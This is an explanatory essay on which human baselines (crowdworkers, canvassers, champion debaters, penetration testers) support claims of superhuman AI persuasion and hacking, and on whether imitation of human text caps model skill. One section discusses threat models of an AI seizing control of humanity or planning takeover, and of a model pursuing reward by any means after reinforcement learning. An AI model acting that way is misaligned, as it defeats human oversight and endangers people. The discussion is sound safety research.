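# Which human baseline matters for judging whether AI persuasion or hacking is superhuman

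## What a human baseline is and four senses of "superhuman"

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specific group of people, under specific conditions, that researchers compare with an AI system's performance. Any claim that AI is superhuman relies on such a baseline, even if the person making the claim doesn't say which one. These claims are now common about persuasion, meaning text or conversation that changes what people believe or do, and hacking, meaning breaking into computer systems. In either field, "better than humans" may mean better than people paid by the hour to fill in online surveys, or better than a world champion.

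The choice of baseline also matters to the theoretical dispute over whether imitation limits a model's skill. Developers first train language models to imitate human text, and some people think a model with only this training cannot exceed human skill. If that ceiling exists, its height depends on whose skill sets it, and a model that beats a random sample of survey-takers may still be far below it.

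### The choices behind a baseline

In chess and quiz shows, AI systems were tested against the best humans available. IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, and IBM's Watson played the *Jeopardy!* champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Language research used a different comparison. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) traced how the makers of popular language benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) set their "human" scores. For one reading test in the SuperGLUE collection, the humans were 2,257 online workers who earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On another test, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the set that the AI systems had to answer. By 2023 the human score ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, and some researchers had concluded that machines understood language better than people do.

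A human baseline depends on which people are sampled. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with a secondary education, while evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually want experts. Even with a fixed list of participants, evaluators must choose whom to count. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) opened a public hacking contest to AI teams, and the best AI team came 20th. This placed it in the top 5% of the 403 teams that registered and the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge. The second figure is more informative because nobody knows how many of the other 245 teams seriously tried.

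Human baselines also differ in how participants are paid and prepared. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) paid 424 workers from the online platform Prolific £15 an hour and dropped those who failed its attention checks. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing AI experiments, paid each of its 24 experienced researchers for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they started. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ten security professionals a flat $2,000 regardless of what they found. A flat fee doesn't guarantee that professionals will try their best, and when they don't, the AI looks stronger than it is.

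Working conditions matter as much, and by 2026 the awkward one is access to AI. The Prolific workers could consult AI tools but not rely on them exclusively. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for business tasks, let its two human participants per task use an AI coding assistant. *TasteVal* gave researchers an AI coder as standard equipment, but they had to design and interpret their experiments without AI help. A person with an AI assistant is a sensible comparison for an employer deciding how to staff a project, but the result is weak evidence of unaided human skill. Time limits raise a similar problem because machines do not tire. Lin and colleagues asked their professionals for at least 10 hours of work, and ran their own AI system for 16 hours but counted only the first 10.

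Finally, a researcher chooses a statistic, which can be the group's mean, the rank an AI would have held among the humans, or the single best human result. *SuperGLUE* (2019) took a majority vote of five trained workers on each question. *TasteVal* took the best human attempt at each task. *Cybench* (2024), a set of hacking challenges from past competitions, records how long the first team needed to solve each one, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

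### Four groups of people

Most comparisons in persuasion and hacking use one of four human groups. Crowdworkers are paid to take part in studies through a platform such as Prolific and are not selected for skill at the task. Incentivized laypeople have no professional experience of the task, but they earn more if they do it better. Domain professionals, such as canvassers and penetration testers, do the task for a living. Organizations hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Elite performers are people or teams with top results in open competition, such as champion debaters and leading hacking teams.

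One research programme on persuasion has recruited from all four. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) define the terms as follows.

| Group | Who they were | Number | Pay | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Random UK Prolific workers | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None |
| Incentivized laypeople | Top performers from a 1,154-person persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 per conversation for results | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of practice in the tournament |
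| Domain professionals | Canvassers from a UK fundraising firm | 19 in one study, 18 in another | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice |
| Elite performers | Semifinalists or better at major international debating competitions | 56 | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8.50 per conversation for results | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice; a say in choosing the issues |

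The rows overlap. Even the random crowdworkers could earn a small bonus, and the laypeople in the second row had already beaten most of a large field. The rows also aren't ranked by skill. Canvassers specialize in raising money from strangers and debaters in winning policy arguments, and there is no reason to expect either group to dominate at the other's work. A gap between the first and last rows reflects differences in money and preparation as well as talent.

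The first two groups hardly appear in hacking baselines, because a person with no training cannot do most of the tasks. The broadest human samples come from open contests. Petrov and Volkov note that entrants in these contests range from casual players to professionals.

### Scoring persuasion and hacking

Persuasion researchers mostly measure attitudes. In the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement afterwards, in percentage points. If the persuasion group averages 58 and a comparable control group averages 50, the effect is 8 points. The team also measured behavior by letting participants donate any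 part of a £1 bonus to charity. Other research uses the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where a poster awards a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. *Change My View?* (2026) uses 293,297 comments from the forum, labeled by whether they won a delta. Deltas come from real arguments rather than staged ones, but they are a coarse measure because the poster may have abandoned the view, revised it, or merely conceded a good point.

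Hacking has more objective scores, at least for simpler tasks. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), each security puzzle hides a string of text, the flag, and submitting it solves the puzzle. Organizers rank teams by puzzles solved and break ties by speed. For AI systems alone, evaluators report a success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gave each system three tries at a flag and averaged the share of challenges solved over three runs. A cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, allows partial credit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts how many of the 32 steps an AI completes on its range The Last Ones, while *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same steps into nine milestones and scores those. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* puts the human time for the whole range at 20 hours, but this is an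 estimate of how long people would take, not a human baseline.

Scoring a penetration test on a real network takes judgment, because no one knows in advance what there is to find. Lin and colleagues totaled each tester's points for valid vulnerabilities, giving each one points for technical difficulty plus a severity weight, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Testers earned full credit for the difficulty of an exploit if they exploited the flaw, and four-fifths of that credit if they only confirmed it. The weights can determine the ranking. Two of the professionals each reported 13 valid vulnerabilities, but one came first with 111.4 points and the other scored 85.8. The second had more severity points (64 against 44), so a client who cared only about damage would have ranked the second higher.

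### Cunningham's four definitions

Even when the sample, conditions and scoring are all fixed, "superhuman" is ambiguous. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) separates four meanings of the word and proposes five mechanisms by which an imitator could outperform the people it imitates.

Let $a(q)$ be the correct answer to a question $q$, $\bar a(q)$ the AI's answer, and $\hat a_i(q)$ the answer of person $i$ out of $m$ people. The AI's error is $E[(a-\bar a)^2]$, the squared distance from the correct answer averaged over the questions. The AI is superhuman if this error is no larger than a human threshold, and the four senses of "superhuman" differ only in that threshold.

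| Definition | Human threshold | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person's error | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Medium | The error of the averaged answer | $E\big[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\hat a_i)^2\big]$ |
| Strong | The best person's error | $\min_{i} E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Super-strong | The error of the best person on each question | $E\big[\min_{i}(a-\hat a_i)^2\big]$ |

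In a small example, three people answer two questions, and the correct answer to both is 0. Person A's errors are 0 and 4, person B's are 4 and 0, and person C's are −2 and −2. A's mean squared error is (0 + 16)/2 = 8, B's is also 8, and C's is 4.

The weak threshold is the mean of these three numbers, 6.67. The medium threshold is 0.44, because it averages the answers before measuring the error, and the three answers to each question average 2/3, whose square is 0.44. The strong threshold is 4, the error of the best single person, C. The super-strong threshold is 0 because each question has a perfect answer, A's on the first and B's on the second.

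An AI that is off by 1 on both questions has a mean squared error of 1. It beats the average person and the best person, but loses to the averaged answer of all three people.

That order can reverse. If the three people had missed by 1, 3 and 5 on every question, all in the same direction, the averaged answer would have a squared error of 9 and the best person a squared error of 1. An AI with a squared error of 4 would then beat the averaged answer and lose to the best person. Averaging reduces error when people's mistakes cancel out, but does little about a mistake they share, so, as Cunningham points out, the medium and strong definitions have no fixed order. The weak threshold can never be lower than the medium one, because the average person's squared error equals the squared error of the averaged answer plus the spread of the individual answers around it (in the first example, 6.67 =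 0.44 + 6.22, up to rounding).

An AI can meet the weak definition by having a lower error than the human average and still do worse than most people. If nine people have an error of 1 and a tenth person, who was not paying attention, has an error of 101, the average is 11. An AI with an error of 10 is then weakly superhuman, even though nine of the ten people did better.

In persuasion and hacking, higher scores are better rather than lower ones, but three of the definitions still apply directly. The weak definition compares means and is the usual basis for saying that an AI out-persuades a group. The strong definition needs a separate estimate for each person. *Cybench*'s first solve times fit the super-strong definition, since the human winner may differ from challenge to challenge. The medium definition has no obvious counterpart in persuasion because conversations can't be averaged,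 but the majority vote in *SuperGLUE* is close to it for questions with fixed answers.

How hard a baseline is to beat depends on the sample of humans as well as the definition. Beating the average champion debater, a "weak" result, may well be harder than beating the best of fifty crowdworkers, a "strong" one. *TasteVal* has a nominally super-strong baseline, the best human attempt on each task, but that may be the better of only two attempts. For one of the competitions in *Cybench*, the fastest time is the best among eight teams that had each solved every challenge.

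### What evaluators disclose about the humans

Readers can judge a human baseline only if they know how the researchers built it, and often they don't. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) checked 115 human baselines from AI evaluations against a checklist drawn from measurement theory. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI.

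A partial remedy is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, developers who use a human baseline report how many people took part, what qualifications they had, and how the evaluators recruited them, including anything that might bias the sample. They also report the human scores with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. They describe the time allowed, the tools available, the incentives for doing well, and how long participants spent on a typical question. Developers without a human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison. The standard's example entry, for an imaginary test, describes 15 experts with PhDs who were paid $200 an hour plus bonuses, 14 of whom rated their own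 effort at 8 out of 10 or higher.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a bad baseline would pass if the developer described it fully. It does not yet cover hacking or persuasion, although McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly simple.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports that AI companies published in spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it performed well in absolute terms. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one of the six, a virology test, the experts took a harder version that required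 them to pick out every correct answer, while the model had to choose only one.

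## Whose skill limits a model that imitates human text

The argument for an imitation ceiling, the supposed limit on models that learn only from human text, has three premises:

1. A language model learns to reproduce text that people wrote.
2. That text records how people persuade each other and how they break into computers.
3. A system that reproduces a record of skill cannot show more skill than the people who left the record.

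If all three hold, a pure imitator persuades and hacks no better than its human sources. Large models learn from famous speeches, legal briefs, advertising copy and winning teams' accounts of how they solved hacking contests, alongside countless posts by people with no special skill at either activity. A model that can reproduce all of this can reproduce the best of it, so any limit is set by the best persuaders and hackers who left a written record, not by the average source. The limit could be higher still, because different people are best at different things and a model might draw on a different person each time.

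Comparing a model with typical people therefore doesn't test the ceiling. Suppose, hypothetically, that the median adult can shift a listener's opinion by 4 points on a 100-point scale and the best persuader alive can shift it by 12. A model that shifts it by 7 is more persuasive than most people, but that result is no evidence against the ceiling, which allows an imitator to reach anything up to 12. A shift of 15 points would be evidence against it.

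### Predicting text and writing it

"Reproduce" loosely describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that actually came next.

Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a list that shows the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a model predicting the list must factor 8,633. The same is true of a list that shows hashes, each followed by the original text. A hash is a scrambled version of a piece of text, such as a password, that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse, so a model that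 predicted the text from the hash would have cracked it. Yudkowsky also points to the results sections of scientific papers. The researchers wrote down what they saw, but a model has to predict how the experiment came out.

Commenters on the essay mostly accepted that prediction has no built-in stopping point at human skill, but they disputed the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from this. He calls it a mathematical truth that the training task is harder than being a human, and infers that models would be unlikely to think as humans do. One critic called this inference invalid, and even a defender of the essay conceded that the best possible score on a task tells us little about the score a particular system can reach. Yudkowsky's own example illustrates the problem, since no amount of pretraining will teach a language model to factor very large numbers on sight. A later reviewer complained that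 the title makes a claim about what the models are, while the examples support only a claim about their training task. The defender replied that the essay needs only the modest point that training goes on rewarding improvement after a model passes human level. That point survives the criticism and removes one reason to expect a ceiling at human skill, but it doesn't show that any model has exceeded human skill.

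A model's writing can also show less skill than its predictions require. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to anticipate their mistakes, and so is less error-prone than the person she plays. But if she plays the part faithfully, the audience still sees the mistakes. Likewise, a model that perfectly predicts mediocre arguments will produce mediocre arguments when asked to continue a mediocre text. For a model to outperform its sources in practice, something has to turn its skill at prediction into better output.

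### Voting among the sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out one way in which this can happen. In their model, $k$ experts produce the training data, and each input $x$ goes to an expert chosen at random. Expert $i$ gives the output $y$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$. With unlimited data, a perfect imitator learns the mixture of all the experts:

$$\bar f(y|x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

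Let $R(f)$ be the average reward, or score, that someone earns by answering according to $f$. Because this average is linear in the probabilities, the imitator's score is the mean of the experts' scores:

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)\le \max_i R(f_i)$$

So the third premise can be proved in this setting. An imitator that samples from exactly what it learned can never beat the best expert, and it does worse unless all the experts are equally good.

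A model that imitates experts can beat the best of them by sampling at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its more likely outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the probabilities it learned, and close to 0 it almost always gives its most likely output. Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if its most likely outputs beat the best expert. Since the most likely output is the one with the most support across the experts, a low temperature acts like a majority vote.

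To see how much a vote can help, take 101 experts who answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. An imitator at temperature 1 is also right 60% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it is right whenever at least 51 of the experts are:

$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{j=51}^{101}\binom{101}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,101-j}\approx 0.98$$

On average 60.6 experts are right, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the majority is wrong only if the number who are right falls about two standard deviations below the mean.

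Shared errors reduce or eliminate this gain. Suppose that all 101 experts hold the same misconceptions about 30% of the questions, and that each independently gets six in seven of the rest right. Each expert still scores 60%. The vote is right on nearly all of the other questions but always wrong on the 30%, so it scores 70% rather than 98%. If the experts make all the same mistakes, the vote also scores 60%.

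The majority vote can also be less accurate than the best expert. If someone who is right 99% of the time replaces one of the 101 independent experts, the majority is still right about 98% of the time, so the imitator is more accurate than the other hundred but less accurate than the new expert. A vote removes rare insights along with rare mistakes. If five hackers in a hundred see an unusual way into a system and most of the others favor the same standard approach, a low-temperature imitator will take the standard approach.

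Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem on chess. They used about a billion games from the website Lichess to train three small models to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They included only games by players rated no higher than 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. They gave the models no board or rules. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

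| Highest-rated player in the data | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No significant gain over the data |

The improvement came mostly from a few positions in each game. For the model limited to 1000-rated players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95% on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea of a vote, because weak players blunder at different moments and most of them avoid any given blunder.

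The third model matters most for the question of elite skill. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it failed to improve because its data were less diverse, and they found that moves in common positions varied less in the 1500 data than in the other two sets. In their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. If that pattern continues upward, voting helps least when the sources are strongest. A rating of 1500 is also far below that of a chess master, so the experiment shows a model surpassing the weak players it learned from rather than the best humans. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors offers no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

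### Drawing on different experts

A vote treats every source alike, but an imitator can do better if its sources know different things. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform every one of its sources. They tested each with simulated experts who wrote about connected facts on fictional people and places, which the language models could not have seen before.

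In skill denoising, a model learns from many experts and gives their most common answer, as in a majority vote. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right, a model that learned from all of them completed over 80% of the facts correctly at a temperature of 0. This can work even though most experts are wrong about any given fact, because about 20 of them agree on the truth while the other 80 give many different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model did about as well as a single expert.

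Skill selection means giving the answer of whoever knows the subject. It works even when non-experts share a misconception, as long as the people who know a subject write more about it. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues derive the condition

$$E\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big]>0$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is expert $a$'s expected score on question $x$ and $g(a|x)$ is the probability that text about $x$ came from $a$. In words, the better expert on a question must also tend to be the one who wrote about it. In the experiments each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, yet with enough experts who kept to their own subjects the model's accuracy was close to perfect.

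Skill generalization means answering a question that no single source could answer. For example, one expert might know where a person was born and another who governs that town, while neither knows who governs the person's birthplace. This was much harder for models. A model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) reached 34% accuracy, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. More varied wording in the training text raised this to 37%. Accuracy passed 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step, because each step was then something one of the experts knew.

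These three types match the first three of the five mechanisms Cunningham proposed two years earlier: noise, specialization, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. Noise and specialization are enough for an imitator to beat the best single person overall, but Cunningham argues that it would need one of the other three to beat the best person on each separate question.

As an example of interpolation, suppose a charity's long, jargon-filled letter raises £2 per reader. One writer removes the jargon and raises £6, while another keeps the jargon but shortens the letter and raises £4. If the effects add up, a model that has seen all three letters can infer that a short letter without jargon would raise £8, although neither writer has tried one. The inference fails if readers dislike jargon only in long letters.

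Priors are the assumptions a learner uses to extend what it has seen to new cases, and a computer's priors may suit a problem better than a person's. Research going back to the 1950s found that simple statistical formulas outperformed experts at clinical judgments based on a few cues. Cunningham could not find a clear case of a language model outperforming people this way, but notes that whether a model shows such knowledge might depend on how a request is worded. A model that imitates people should answer as a person would if asked where Venus will be on June 16, but it might use a pattern in the data that no person had noticed if asked to complete an observation of Venus on that date.

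Tacit knowledge is the mechanism most relevant to persuasion. People can often tell that a text is convincing without being able to write one themselves. A model that learns to predict their judgments could search for text they would rate highly, and so write better than any of them. Cunningham cites a system trained on human ratings of summaries. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, but it isn't clear that the human writers were trying to please the same raters. Training on ratings also goes beyond imitating what people write, so this example is only indirect evidence about the limit on models that imitate human text.

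For some tasks, human performance is the ceiling by definition. If a sentence means whatever most readers take it to mean, no machine can understand it better than they do. This is not true of persuasion or hacking, where success depends on whether the listener changes their mind or how the computer responds, and a method nobody has used before can work. Hacking also seems well suited to skill selection, because an attack on a company may involve web applications, passwords and several operating systems, and few people are expert in all of them. A model that matched a good specialist at each stage could outperform every individual hacker without inventing anything. The framework of Abreu and colleagues leaves out the invention of new techniques, which they call skill discovery.

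### Reasons the ceiling could be lower

All of these mechanisms depend on what people wrote down. Cunningham's formal model includes the case where people record only part of their experience, and the imitator then does worse than they do on any question outside the record. Much elite skill probably goes unrecorded. A champion debater adjusts to a judge's expression, and a canvasser decides within seconds whether to keep talking at a doorstep, but a transcript shows only the words. Published solutions to hacking puzzles usually describe the route that worked and omit the failed attempts. People who find valuable flaws in real systems also have reasons to keep quiet. The second premise, that text records these skills, is therefore only partly true, and probably least true for the best performers.

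A model that imitates human text benefits from specialization because people mostly write about what they know. Cunningham conjectures that if people write just as much about what they don't know, the model learns an average of everyone's beliefs and does worse than specialists on their own subjects. This may be a problem in politics, where the people who argue most are not always the best informed, nor necessarily the most persuasive.

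A model that imitates human text may not produce excellent writing even when its training data includes some, because it continues a passage the way such passages usually continue. Cunningham quotes a blogger's remark that a more intelligent question gets a more intelligent answer, just as a question in Spanish gets an answer in Spanish. A plain request for a persuasive message may get a typical message, while a prompt that resembles the opening of a great speech may get something better. If a pure imitator loses to experts, the prompt may be the reason. Developers can make this problem worse by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on answers written by paid workers, which teaches it to imitate people who are mostly not experts.

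Long tasks are also harder to imitate because a small mistake can put the imitator in a situation its sources never faced. It then has no example to follow, and further mistakes take it further from what they did. A skilled hacker rarely gets into the kind of trouble that a less skilled imitator is in after an hour, so records of skilled hacking contain few examples of how to recover.

### Imitation as a safety argument

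Some researchers welcome a limit on what imitators can do because it would make imitators safe. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an AI that seized control of humanity and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and they think very few who did would accept human extinction. Since training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from humans, a very advanced one should be less likely to behave this way.

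Cohen and Hutter then reply to six arguments for the opposite view. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) makes one of them. It argues that because people plan, a good imitator of their decisions should learn something like their planning, but may learn it slightly wrong. For instance, a person plans over a limited period, but the model might learn to plan without that limit and pursue goals in ways that no person would. Krueger was unsure how much this matters and allowed that the errors might be harmless. Cohen and Hutter answer that an advanced predictor should be able to tell human planning from unlimited planning, because all of its data show the human kind.

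Another of the six is about a model that comes to treat its situation as a story about a superintelligent AI taking over the world, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model would write what a human author would write, and that the plan in the story would not work because human authors don't know how to take over the world. This reply depends on the imitation ceiling. If a model can combine what thousands of specialists know into a plan that none of them could have made, the limits of human authors are less reassuring.

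Matthew Barnett made a broader version of this criticism when Grilo (2024) shared the paper on a discussion forum. Barnett agreed that imitation is probably safe but thought the reasoning was weak. Barnett argued that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, and that we have no data on what people would do with that much power. On this view, imitators would be safe because they are weak, and Barnett doubted that weakness is a good long-term safety strategy. Grilo answered that most people don't seek extreme power even when they could, and that a good imitator wouldn't either. Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want mass death, and that someone could build a model that imitates them. Grilo thought such groups would be unable to afford the most capable models.

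Barnett seems right about where the argument is weakest. Human-like motives and human-level ability are separate protections, and the history that Cohen and Hutter cite cannot show how much each contributed. The chess results complicate the argument further, because a model sampled at a low temperature plays better than anyone it imitated, so an observer could tell it apart from them. Even if training aims at an imitation that nobody can distinguish from a human, a user who lowers the temperature no longer gets one.

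### What reinforcement learning changes

Cohen and Hutter restrict their claim to imitators, which they contrast with systems that developers train to be as competent as possible. Today's leading models belong partly in the second group. After pretraining, developers apply reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results and can therefore produce behavior that no human demonstrated. Chess and Go programs surpassed the best humans by playing against themselves and learning from who won, and Cunningham notes that this is not imitation. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay remarked that by 2024 the question of what a pure text predictor could do was only of theoretical interest.

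Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, and hacking attempts are easier to score than persuasion attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers can now score large numbers of attempts automatically by checking answers or running code. Capture-the-flag puzzles fit this approach because a program can check the flag. For tasks without exact answers, developers often use a second model to estimate how people would judge the result, but Yang and colleagues note that its scores are only a proxy for the real goal. To reward persuasion, developers have to use such a proxy or measure real people's reactions, which is slower.

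Developers often penalize a model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its pretrained version, so a limit on imitation might carry over to the final model if the penalty were strong enough. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that for an idealized imitator the penalty can be a weak constraint. A careful imitator in a new situation cannot rule out actions that its human sources would never take, so it assigns them a small probability. Suppose it assigns a probability of about one in a million to the idea that, after some unprecedented event, people would start to pursue the reward by any means. A model that then behaves this way incurs a total penalty of about 20 bits over its whole lifetime (one in a million is roughly $2^{-20}$), rather than 20 bits at every step.

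Suppose a current model, trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, beats the world's leading hackers. This would show that the two methods together can exceed the best humans, but not that imitation alone can. Someone who believes in a ceiling on pure imitation could credit the excess to reinforcement learning.

That defense fails if the ability was already present after pretraining and reinforcement learning only made it more reliable. Researchers test this by giving the pretrained model, called the base model, many attempts at each problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school-level math problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved 23.5% of them with one random attempt each, and all 29 within 64 attempts. On these problems, training had made the model better at finding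 answers it could already find with enough attempts.

The evidence is more mixed on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose accuracy on 120 competition math problems rose from 10% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They first tried to match this by making the base model favor its likelier answers more strongly, much like lowering the temperature. This brought no consistent gain, so on these problems reinforcement learning did more than favor the answers most common among the model's sources. They then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the improvement, so the imitator could still produce most of the writing but required the trained model's choices at a few decisive points.

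One reason ordinary reinforcement learning might rarely go beyond the base model is that a problem the model never solves yields no reward, so the problems that most require new methods teach it nothing (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026). That paper's remedy is a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning mostly sharpens skills where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behavior near the edge of its competence. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which prolonged training enabled models to solve some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling.

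The experiments on the 29 school problems and the 120 competition problems tested small models on mathematics, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning adds to a leading model's hacking or persuasion. Counting successes over many attempts can also overstate the base model's ability. Answers in the competition that Zhang, Lu and colleagues used are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. Luck matters less in a long attack on a computer network, where dozens of steps have to work in order. In persuasion, repeated attempts have little practical value, because a persuader cannot restart a conversation with a listener who has forgotten the earlier attempts.

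## Which question each human comparison answers

An imitation ceiling would limit a model to the skill of the best humans, so testing for one requires a comparison with the best humans. Most people who compare AI with humans have more practical questions. A company may want to know whether to rent an AI system or hire penetration testers, and a government may want to know whether a new model will turn amateurs into capable criminals. Comparing the AI with a world champion does little to answer either question. For practical questions, the right comparison is usually with what would happen without the AI.

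| Question | Comparator | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI exceed anything humans can do? | The best humans | Skill at the same task, with humans at their best |
| Can AI replace paid staff? | Professionals at equal cost | Useful work for the money |
| How much does AI help an unskilled attacker? | The same attacker without AI | The difference in success |
| Do defenses built against people still hold? | The strongest attackers they were designed for | Whether attacks succeed, and at what cost |
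| How does AI change public opinion? | The persuasion it displaces | The net change across the population |

### Exceeding the best humans

If someone claims that AI can do what no human can, a single human who can do it proves them wrong. Researchers therefore need to find the strongest people and give them enough time, money and preparation to do their best.

One way to keep "better than most people" apart from "better than anyone" is to grade tasks by how few people can do them. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define a task's difficulty as

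$$L=-\log_B(p)$$

where $p$ is the share of the world's population that would succeed and $B$ is a base that they estimate separately for each ability. If $B$ is 10, a task that one person in 1,000 can do is at level 3, and a task that one in 100,000 can do is at level 5. An AI that gets no further than level 3 outperforms nearly everyone, but about 80,000 people alive can do level 5 tasks that it can't. The weakness of the method is the estimate of $p$. Romero and colleagues ask a language model to extrapolate from people who took school and reasoning tests to the whole world, and it is hard to check such an estimate for very rare skills.

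### Replacing paid staff

An employer compares an AI system with the people it would otherwise pay. Lin and colleagues ran two versions of their AI system, ARTEMIS, for penetration testing, at costs of $18.21 and $59 an hour. The average American penetration tester earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour, so comparing a human tester with the more expensive version is close to an equal-cost comparison.

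In the ten hours that counted, the cheap version found 6 valid vulnerabilities and the expensive version found 9, while the ten professionals averaged about 7 each. At these hourly rates, each valid vulnerability cost about $30 with the cheap version, $66 with the expensive one and $87 with a professional.

These figures exclude some of the work. Five of the cheap version's 11 reports were invalid, and an employer would have to pay someone to check them. A member of the research team also watched the AI systems the whole time, ready to stop them. If a company paid a professional $60 an hour to do that, each valid vulnerability from the cheap version would cost about $130, more than one found by a professional working alone. The cheap version would again cost less if one person could watch several systems at once, or if nobody needed to watch. A salary also understates what an employee costs,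 since it excludes benefits and idle time.

For this question, researchers should let the AI work at full speed, because speed is part of what the employer is buying. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI persuaders to human typing speed and message length, and the AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared. That result helps explain why the AI was persuasive, but no fundraising firm would use it with those limits.

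The test also has to resemble the work the AI would do. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could replace professional persuaders in text-based campaigns, but this doesn't cover canvassers who meet people face to face. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* likewise says that, for AI systems in general, tests of separate mental abilities can't replace testing a system on the whole job it will do.

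### Helping an unskilled attacker

An attacker with AI should be compared with the same kind of attacker without it. Researchers call the difference uplift, and a randomized trial is the most direct way to measure it. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran one at the research organization RAND. They gave about half of 157 participants access to leading 2025 models, and all participants attempted multi-step attacks.

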